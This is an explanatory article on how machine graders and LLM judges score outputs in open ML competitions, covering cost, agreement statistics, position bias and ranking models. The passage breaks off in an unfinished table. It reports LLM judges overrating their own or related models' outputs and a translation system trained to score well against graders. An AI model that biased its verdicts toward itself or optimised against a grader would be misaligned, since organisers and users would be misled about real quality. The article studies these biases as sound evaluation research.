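# Using machine graders to judge machine-learning outputs in open competitions

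## What open competitions measure and why machines do the grading

An open competition in machine learning is a contest or standing leaderboard that outside teams may enter and that ranks their systems by a common procedure. Both the teams and their systems are called contestants. Such competitions exist in nearly every branch of the field, and their value as measurements depends on someone other than the builder setting the test. Cohn makes this point in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, but also complains that competitions can draw researchers towards problems that are easy to assess.

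A chess match or an image-labelling task is easy to assess, but translations, essays, summaries and conversations are harder because many different outputs can be good. Organisers who want to compare systems on such tasks either pay people to judge or use a grader, meaning any program that scores or compares contestants' outputs. Some graders are simple formulas. Many are machine-learning models, including large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that are given an output and asked to rate it.

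### Four forms of open competition

The prize contest is probably the most familiar form of open competition. On Kaggle, a platform owned by Google, an organiser publishes a task and a training set, keeps a test set hidden, and rewards the teams whose entries score best on it. In *Competition platforms*, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) describe this design using David Donoho's "Common Task Framework", which consists of public training data, competitors with a shared task, and a "scoring referee" that runs each entry on hidden data. They report that Kaggle has over 16 million registered users, more than ten times as many as any other platform in their survey. The referee can be a very short program, since it only has to compare predictions with stored answers. Some contests have no stored answers, however. A contest between dialogue systems, for example, needs people to talk to them, and only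 two of the eight platforms in the survey supported this kind of human evaluation.

Researchers also organise contests among themselves, called shared tasks, usually more for publication and standing than for money. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best known one for translation. Each year its organisers release new texts, teams send back translations within a couple of weeks, and the organisers publish a ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams entered 36 of them, and the organisers collected translations from the other 24, mostly LLMs and online translation services. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs shared tasks for search. Teams run their search engines on the same set of queries, and assessors judge which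 of the returned documents are relevant.

A standing leaderboard has no closing date. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare the answers of two chat models and vote for the better one. AlpacaEval instead uses an LLM judge, which is an LLM prompted to score one output or choose between two, to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens would class ongoing evaluations like these as benchmarks, not contests. The distinction matters little for the question of who does the grading, because teams still enter their models and want to rank first.

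Bittensor, finally, is a network that pays its participants in a cryptocurrency called TAO. It consists of "subnets", each devoted to one task, such as generating text or folding proteins. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes each subnet as a marketplace whose creator sets the task and how it is scored. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score their work, and the scores affect everyone's pay. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. Unusually, the people who run the graders earn money in the same system as the contestants.

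### Checkable and open-ended tasks

All four forms can host two very different kinds of task. One is the checkable task, where a program can follow a fixed procedure to determine whether an output is right, such as comparing a number with the stored answer or running submitted code against a set of tests. The program doesn't need to be able to do the task itself. For example, a few lines of code can confirm the answer to a mathematics problem they could never solve. These checks sometimes fail because the stored answer is wrong or the tests are too loose, but anyone can then inspect and repair them.

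Open-ended tasks have no such procedure. In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão gives three reasons why contests in areas such as text summarisation or music composition are hard to design: they lack a ground truth, several solutions can be equally valid, and the evaluation depends on who does it.

A single sentence of translation shows all of this. The German fragment "Die sehr hungrige Raupe schlüpfte" comes from sample data that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, supply with their annotation software. A literal English version would be "The very hungry caterpillar hatched". "The ravenous caterpillar came out of its egg" is just as defensible, and a publisher of picture books and a publisher of biology textbooks might well disagree about which to print. The sample data offer three candidates:

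- "The famished larva hatched" keeps the meaning but sounds clinical.
- "The hungry caterpillar hatched" drops the "very".
- "The very hungry caterpillar ate" is wrong, because *schlüpfte* means "hatched".

Suppose a grader counts how many of a candidate's words also occur in the literal version. The mistranslation scores four out of five, and "The famished larva hatched" scores two out of four. More reference translations would help somewhat, but nobody can write down every good translation.

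The reference itself is also open to dispute. At WMT25, professional translators produced references for 15 of the language pairs that had human judging, and those references reached the top group in only six. Kocmi and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the annotators' tastes, since judging open-ended tasks involves taste.

Many real tasks combine checkable and open-ended questions. Tests can establish that a program runs correctly, for example, but whether another engineer could maintain it is open-ended.

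### What human judging costs

The obvious remedy is to ask people, as WMT does. For most language pairs in 2025, its annotators marked each error in a translation as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues list the number of judgements and the average time per passage for 14 language pairs. Those figures work out to about 106,000 judgements and 2,100 hours of work, or a little over a minute per judgement. The organisers called a full manual evaluation "infeasible", so annotators judged only about half of the test material and roughly 18 of the some 30 to 45 systems per language pair. Judging every system on every text at the same pace would have taken around four times as long.

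The number of judgements is hard to cut because individual judgements are noisy. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues on English–Japanese translation, two professional translators who scored the same passage one translation at a time differed by an average of 20 points out of 100. Showing annotators three translations of a passage side by side reduced the disagreement to 17 points and the average time per translation by about 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. This saving is useful, but the time needed remains of the same order of magnitude.

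Machine graders do. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, priced one pass over 10,000 translated passages from English into Russian:

| Who grades | Cost per 10,000 passages | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | $48,920 | about 3,542 |
| Bilingual assessor without translation training | $6,500–6,865 | about 1,625–1,717 |
| Three LLMs, with an LLM merging their reports | $1,720 | – |
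| One LLM, depending on the model | $20–385 | – |

The human figures work out to about 21 minutes per passage for a professional, compared with little more than one minute at WMT25. The gap is probably partly because Popov and colleagues asked for a more detailed error report, and partly because they counted all the labour they observed instead of typical completion times. The professional rate is also under $14 an hour, so organisers in a more expensive labour market would pay more. Even with this uncertainty about the human figure, the LLM figure is far lower, and an LLM needs no recruiting or scheduling for each new language.

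The LLMs' verdicts are useful as well as cheap. Popov and colleagues also tested how often each grader picked the better of two translations, using other professionals' annotations as the standard. The merged report of the three LLMs was right in 69.3% of cases, compared with 68.0% for an assessor and 75.3% for a professional. The test covered only one language pair, which was well-resourced. Still, an organiser with 60 systems and a limited budget will find it hard to turn down LLM grading.

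### Three troubles with machine graders

The problem behind everything that follows is that a machine grader may need the same kind of ability the contestants are being tested on. To notice that "ate" is wrong in the caterpillar sentence, a grader has to understand *schlüpfte*, and the competition tests how well contestants understand German. In such cases, the grader's competence is in doubt for the same reasons as the contestants', and its own scores cannot settle that doubt. The grader has to be checked against outside evidence, which is usually human verdicts but can also be test items with answers known in advance.

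Machine grading can go wrong in at least three ways, and all of them occurred at WMT25. The organisers averaged the scores of five machine graders to decide which systems people would judge. Two were LLM judges, and the other three were trained metrics, programs that have learned from human ratings to compute a quality score. Because people then judged the selected systems, the machine ranking can be compared with the human one.

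*The grader may be wrong.* In one task, translation into Egyptian Arabic, many systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead. Kocmi and colleagues think that metrics which estimate quality without a reference translation would probably overlook this, because their input typically doesn't specify the target language. Human judges gave the four systems with the best automatic rank between 1.4 and 3.7 points out of 100, and gave GPT-4.1, which ranked well below them, 77.0. The graders also contradicted one another. The organisers sorted the translations of each paragraph into ten bands of quality under each grader. In about 24% of cases, the highest and lowest bands for the same translation were six or more apart, which means at least one grader must have been badly wrong.

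The two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were also among the systems being ranked. A model may rate its own translations higher for reasons unrelated to quality. It is unclear whether either model benefited here, because the published ranking combines the scores they gave with those of the three trained metrics.

*Contestants may optimise against the grader.* Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs. Its developers had trained it to score well on two graders closely related to ones in the organisers' average. One was a larger version of a trained metric, and the other used the same judging prompt with a different LLM. Human judges placed the system second for Russian and Czech but between eighth and twelfth for Japanese, and overall they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues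 say only that the training "may" explain the discrepancy. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open models in 10 language pairs, so for most languages the graders overrated a system that was nonetheless good.

These problems need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. A more accurate grader will make fewer errors about dialect but may still give its own writing higher scores. If the grader is unrelated to any model in the competition, teams can still optimise their entries for it once they know which grader it is.

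The organisers had anticipated some of this. When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released the automatic results ahead of the human ones in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. For 2026, the organisers plan to have people judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and will not publish a preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026). Few competitions have the volunteers and sponsors for this much human judging.

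### Measuring wins and agreement

Comparing a grader with people requires a few standard quantities. A verdict is one decision by a grader or a person about one output or one pair of outputs, such as "this translation gets 70" or "A is better than B".

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the **win rate**, the share of comparisons a system wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. A system that wins 55 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 35 has a win rate of 60%. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponents, because a system that has faced only the strongest rivals will have a lower one than an equally good system that has faced weak ones.

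The next quantity measures whether a grader and a person reach the same verdicts on individual items (verdict-level agreement). The plain percentage is misleading here, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. **Cohen's kappa** subtracts that share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a grader and a person each choose between A and B for 100 pairs of translations, each picks A half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Guessing at those rates would give 50% agreement, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

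The correction can be large. If both raters instead label outputs "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and each says "acceptable" 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same 80% observed agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly below chance.

A competition, however, publishes an order of systems and not a list of verdicts, so organisers also need to know whether grader and people produce the same order (ranking-level agreement). **Kendall's tau** takes every pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

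τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four systems form six pairs. If the grader's ranking reverses one pair, τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

Kappa and tau can differ widely for the same grader. Random mistakes on single items tend to cancel out over a few hundred verdicts, so a grader with a mediocre kappa can still rank the systems well. A consistent bias towards one contestant remains however many verdicts the organisers collect. Swapping first and second place lowers tau by the same amount as swapping third and fourth, which is a weakness in a contest with a prize.

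## How a machine grader turns outputs into scores and rankings

Every grader takes in some text and returns a number or a choice. Graders differ in what text they take in, how they compute the result, and whether their developers trained them on human judgments. A competition then needs a second calculation to rank the systems from thousands of these results.

### Metrics and reward models

The oldest graders still in use count shared words. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, measures how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference. It fails on the caterpillar sentence much as the simple word count did. It scores "The very hungry caterpillar ate" above "The hungry caterpillar hatched" because only the mistranslation shares a four-word sequence with the literal version. Such errors partly cancel out over a whole test set, and BLEU takes very little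 computation. But on complex or creative tasks, BLEU and ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, often correlate only weakly with human judgement, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026).

COMET is a widely used trained metric for translation. Its developers started with a language model already trained on text in many languages and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjusted the model until that number came close to the scores that human annotators had given to translations in past WMT competitions. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference as input, though a second version doesn't need the reference. Because COMET doesn't depend on exact word matches, it can give credit for "ravenous" where the reference has "very hungry".

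However, COMET is dependable only on the kind of text it was trained on. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it empty lines in place of English–German translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the empty lines averaged 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system. When they submitted a system's Russian translations as Ukrainian, the score was 0.807, only slightly below the 0.832 for its actual Ukrainian translations. This resembles the problem with Egyptian Arabic at WMT25. The researchers recommend setting the scores of empty and wrong-language outputs to zero before averaging. They also found that an obsolete version of the software gave the same English–Chinese translations 0.911 instead of 0.862, so organisers need to score all contestants with the same version.

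A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to give an output a single quality score. Developers mostly build reward models to train chatbots, but one can also grade a competition. It reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The standard training objective is to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

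loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the human choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

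### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. The organiser writes instructions for a general-purpose model, which returns its verdict as text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the practice, and describes judges that score a single answer, judges that compare two answers, and judges that also read a reference solution.

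Scoring answers one at a time requires the least grading, because the number of verdicts grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But a scale of 1 to 10 is coarse, and the scores may shift when the organiser changes the judge model. Comparing two answers can reveal smaller differences, but ten systems form 45 pairs and sixty form 1,770.

A reference solution helps most where the judge is prone to mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics problems, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it.

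Organisers can also supply a rubric, a written set of criteria for the verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares three short rubrics. In the first, the judge picks the better or correct response. In the second, it rejects any response with a material error, and in the third, it checks the factual support before choosing. The order in which a rubric lists the possible scores can also affect which score the judge gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this effect and rotates the order so that each score appears equally often in each position.

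### One comparison, step by step

Suppose an organiser wants to compare two systems' translations of the caterpillar sentence. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. A program builds a prompt from the German sentence, an instruction to choose the better English version, and the two translations. It labels the translations "A" and "B" and leaves out the names of the systems, so that a famous name cannot sway the verdict.
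2. The judge answers "A", "B" or "tie", and the program records the answer.
3. The program sends the prompt again with the two translations in the opposite order.
4. If the same translation wins both times, its system gets a win. If the two runs disagree, the program records a tie.

Labels that seem neutral can bias a grader. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, an early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs, but in only 11% after they renamed the two assistants, so it had partly been choosing by label. The scoring program must also be able to read the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer in free text and could not extract a verdict in about 24% of cases. He then forced the model to fill in a fixed field.

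### Position bias

The second run is there because of position bias, a judge's tendency to choose an answer for its place in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with 2,391 comparisons by human experts, and showed every pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would then choose the first-placed answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. They had switched off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, so the figures may differ with it on.

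After the swap, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Repeating the identical prompt would not have exposed the problem. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because it kept making the same biased choice.

How often verdicts fail the swap test depends heavily on the task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight LLM judges compared chatbot answers containing advertising. On average, 31% of verdicts failed the test, and the most consistent judge failed it 24% of the time.

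The direction of a judge's position bias can change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped, and its two verdicts conflicted on 329 pairs. In 273 of those, it chose whichever summary came second. An organiser therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its results on another.

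Most of these reversals occur on pairs that are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six LLM judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by readability. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the swap for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking but only 66% of the closest ones. For close pairs, a tie is often a fair description, and a judge that produces many ties can still rank the field tolerably. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of pairs overall, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. (This is Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical orders.)

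Judging every pair twice doubles the cost of grading. A cheaper option is to judge each pair once, with the two outputs in random order. Individual verdicts remain unreliable, but on average neither system benefits from its position.

### Using the judge's whole distribution

Recording a tie whenever two runs disagree discards information. Before an LLM writes a verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, including "A" and "B". Suppose a judge gives a translation a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The two written verdicts conflict, so the standard procedure records a tie. But the average probability is 70%, which is a reasonably clear preference.

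Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this kind of averaging on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, combining the probabilities from both answer orders before deciding raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. They counted a tie as half right, so much of the gain comes from resolving ties correctly.

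The same idea works for judges that score single answers. The program usually keeps only the most probable score, but it can instead take the mean by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. Wang and colleagues give the example of two short stories that tie when the program keeps the most probable score, which is 5 out of 5 for both. With the mean, the first story wins by 3.84 to 3.31 because the judge put more probability on low scores for the second.

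In 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test data, the mean identified the human-preferred answer more often than the most probable score did. When GPT-4o scored single answers without first writing out its reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88%. The advantage was usually smaller when the judge reasoned before scoring, because the reasoning tended to concentrate nearly all of the probability on one score. These experiments used models from 2024, and organisers may not be able to apply the method to newer ones. Most of the providers studied by Norman and colleagues don't disclose the probabilities it requires.

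### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to rank contestants is to compare each one with the same fixed baseline and sort them by win rate. AlpacaEval 2 does this on 805 prompts with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline, and Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts and a March 2023 version. A new contestant needs only one set of comparisons, however many systems are already on the leaderboard. The drawback is that contestants are never compared directly with each other. If two contestants are far better than the baseline, each will win nearly every comparison, and their order will depend on the few they lose.

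When contestants do meet each other, the Bradley–Terry model can correct for how strong each one's opponents were. It gives each system *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference in strength:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the same function as in the reward-model loss, but with a strength for each system instead of a score for each answer. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

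Suppose P beats Q in 60 of 100 comparisons, Q beats R in 270 of 300, and P never meets R. The results are:

| System | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Bradley–Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 60 | 60% | 2.60 |
| Q | 400 | 310 | 77.5% | 2.20 |
| R | 300 | 30 | 10% | 0 |

Q has the highest win rate only because it played most of its matches against R, which it usually beat. The model ranks P first. P's odds against Q are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 gives a gap in strength of about 0.41. Q's odds against R are 9, which gives a gap of about 2.20. Only the gaps matter, so R's strength can be set to zero. P and R never played each other, but the model predicts that P would beat R with odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or about 93% of the time.

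That prediction holds only if a single number per system is enough. If P beat Q, Q beat R and R beat P, no set of strengths could reproduce all three results. Brocai and Becker looked for such cycles among their school texts and found almost none with any of their six judges. Most of the inconsistencies were milder, with a judge calling P and Q equal and Q and R equal but preferring P to R. Small differences that add up to a noticeable one would produce this pattern.

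### Estimating the reliability of each judge

The standard model treats every verdict as equally informative. That is a poor assumption when an organiser uses several LLM judges and some of them are close to guessing. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γₖ (gamma) for each judge *k*:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ))

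Gamma measures how sensitive a judge is to differences in quality. If one system's strength is 1 higher than another's, a judge with a gamma of 2 prefers the stronger system 88% of the time, while a judge with a gamma of 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. When every gamma is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The program estimates the strengths and the gammas together, without any human labels. Judges whose verdicts fit the common order get a higher gamma than erratic judges, so their verdicts affect the ranking more. Doubling every gamma and halving every strength would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so Xu, Tan and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the gammas to add up to zero.

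In a test on Chatbot Arena conversations with ten LLM judges, the method produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.9955 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. Equal weighting put GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models, while the new method put it first, as human voters did. Both correlations are high, so the gain is mostly in details such as GPT-4's position.

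The method matters more for the stated uncertainty. Xu, Tan and colleagues simulated judges of unequal reliability and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true strength 95% of the time. Under equal weighting, the intervals contained the true strength less often, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons. This happened because the estimates were slightly off, and more data only narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

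But a judge gets a high gamma for agreeing with the other judges, whether or not they are right. If nine of ten judges favoured flowery writing, the tenth would get a low gamma for disagreeing.

### Random error and bias

Suppose P truly beats Q in 52% of comparisons, and a grader gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random. The grader credits P with 80% of P's true wins and 20% of Q's, so P's measured win rate is 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 51.2%. P is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

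A second grader makes far fewer mistakes, but they all favor Q. It gives Q 5% of P's wins, which leaves P with 0.52 × 0.95 = 49.4% and puts it behind. Only 2.6% of this grader's verdicts are wrong, yet it gets the order wrong, unlike the grader with a 20% error rate. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that bias can disturb a ranking even when a judge's accuracy is high.

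More verdicts help only the random grader. A common rule of thumb is to trust a lead once it exceeds two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a percentage. P's lead would reach that threshold after about 2,500 comparisons with perfect verdicts and about 7,000 with the random grader. With the biased grader, the threshold is reached after about 28,000 comparisons, but with Q wrongly in the lead. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for responding to judge bias with ever more comparisons.

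To measure how much random error an LLM judge adds, Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on identical inputs, with the setting that should make an LLM always choose its most probable next word. About 5% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 still changed between runs. The changes mostly averaged out, and the sets of top-ranked systems were the same in all ten runs. With two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge.

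Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems were too small to distinguish from chance. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts, so an organiser would gain more from adding prompts than from rerunning the judge on the existing ones.

Chance also inflates the winner's score, because the system at the top of a noisy leaderboard is likely to be both good and lucky. This inflation shrinks as the test grows, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical correction for it.

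Judges that make errors equally often can damage a ranking by different amounts. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The ranking suffered most when the errors fell on pairs far apart in quality. Mistaking the worst system for the best pulls both towards the middle of the ranking, which distorts it more than mistaking the second-best for the best.

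Differences between judges are harder to deal with than differences between runs, because repeating one judge's runs does not show which judge is right. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18–29% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders, although these figures are sensitive to some answers cut off by a length limit. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which he expected a particular system to win, for example because it was the newer model. Twelve of these expectations held in every Gemini run, but only 8 held under every judge that assessed them.

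Whether a judge's bias can be detected from its verdicts alone depends on what the bias attaches to. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of bias to the Bradley–Terry model. Position bias can be estimated because each answer can appear both first and second, and the difference between the two runs shows the effect of position. A preference for a fixed trait of the answer, such as its length or its resemblance to the judge's own writing, can't be separated from quality in this way, because the trait is present in every comparison the answer takes part in. The verdicts reveal only the sum of the answer's quality and the bonus for the trait, so a good answer without a bonus would produce the same wins as a weaker answer whose bonus makes up the difference.

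To test the consequences, Xu, Zeng and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so that they knew the quality of each answer. Five answers in each set were fully correct, and about half of all answers contained extra phrases that sounded authoritative but added nothing. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a ranking by wins found on average only half of the five correct answers, and more comparisons didn't improve it. To separate quality from the bonus, an organiser needs information from outside the verdicts, and can get it by showing the judge the same content with and without the trait or by checking some verdicts against labels from a trusted source.

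## Graders that favour outputs like their own

Organisers probably worry more about an answer's resemblance to the judge's own writing than about any other trait that can sway a judge. At WMT25, such a resemblance could have helped GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were both judges and contestants.

The problem takes at least three forms. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the same maker, as when one GPT model overrates another. Preference leakage can occur when developers train a small model on answers written by a larger one, as they often do. The small model picks up some of the larger one's habits, so the larger model or a close relative may overrate it when judging a competition, even if the small model comes from a different maker.

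All three are hard to measure because a judge can also prefer such answers for the good reason that they are better.

### Splitting a self-advantage into quality and bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 60 times. An even split would be 50, so the raw self-advantage is 10 points. Experts then establish that the judge's answers are better on 56 of the questions. Quality explains 6 of the 10 points, leaving 4 unexplained.

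Even those 4 points needn't be self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly has probably misunderstood it, and might accept the same kind of mistake from anyone. To check, the experts replace each of the judge's answers with one by another model that did equally well against the rival on that question. The verdicts might look like this:

| Answer compared with the rival's | Picked when better (56 questions) | Picked when worse (44 questions) | Total |
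|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Another model's, equally good | 52 | 6 | 58 |

The judge gives its own answers only 2 more wins than it gives equally good answers by others. So the raw 10 points consist of 6 points of quality, 2 of ordinary misjudgement and 2 of self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five LLMs answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, then judge their own answers against the others'. DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of its comparisons by its own verdicts, but 66% by the answer key. Of its 23-point lead over an even split, 16 points came from better answers and 7 from overrating itself. The weaker models underrated themselves.

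### Gold judgements and known answers

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgements" as a stand-in for true quality. Its DBG score is the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the gold judgements of the same answers. However, the gold judgements also come from LLMs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same three gold judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which decided by majority vote. None of the three was among the models under test, but they may still share a bias with the judge. If the judge and the gold judges all overrate long answers, for instance, the DBG score will miss that error.

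Tasks with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 LLMs judge their own answers against those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. To measure accuracy, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

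Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, the choice was right 97% of the time. On general knowledge and programming, the figures for it and the largest Llama model were between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer to a mathematics problem and the other model had the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Such cases are rare, because a strong model is seldom the one that got the problem wrong. An organiser can therefore expect a strong judge to misjudge few of its own answers overall, but to be poor at finding its own mistakes.

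### How much of the bias is ordinary misjudgement

The 86% figure lacks a comparison. It doesn't show how often Qwen2.5-72B would have accepted somebody else's wrong answer to the same problems.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including those by Mahbub and Feng and by both Chen groups. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, they also showed the judge another model's losing answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' general uncertainty on questions they had failed. The remaining 10.4% was preference beyond what the judges showed for other models' losing answers. After this adjustment, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

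The effect of the control varied widely between models. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

The control removed about 99% of self-preference on mathematics but less on open-ended tasks: 83% on translation, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions that test truthfulness. The overall figure of 89.6% therefore probably overstates the reduction for the kinds of competition that need an LLM judge. However, when judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less favourable to their own inferior summaries than to those of other models.

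The control is weaker on these tasks too, because two answers that lost to the same rival may not be equally bad. As a partial check, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's overall win rate with that of the models whose answers replaced its own. The correlation was 0.85, so the replacements were at least roughly similar in ability.

The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, having judges reason before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference with reasoning than without. But Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary models told to think step by step, while the largest improvements in the earlier study came from models specially trained to reason at length.

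### Comparing answers of equal quality

The judges in these studies are mostly models from 2024 or earlier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, many of them newer, with a method that needs no human labels:

1. Each model answers the same 100 prompts from AlpacaEval.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to a prompt count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.
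3. Each model judges its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. Its self-choice rate is the share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times.
4. The same model judges pairs of equal answers by two other models, one of which the researchers designate in advance. The baseline is the share of pairs in which it picks the designated answer both times.

The bias is the self-choice rate minus the baseline. Four of the results show the range:

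| Judge | Self-choice rate | Baseline | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
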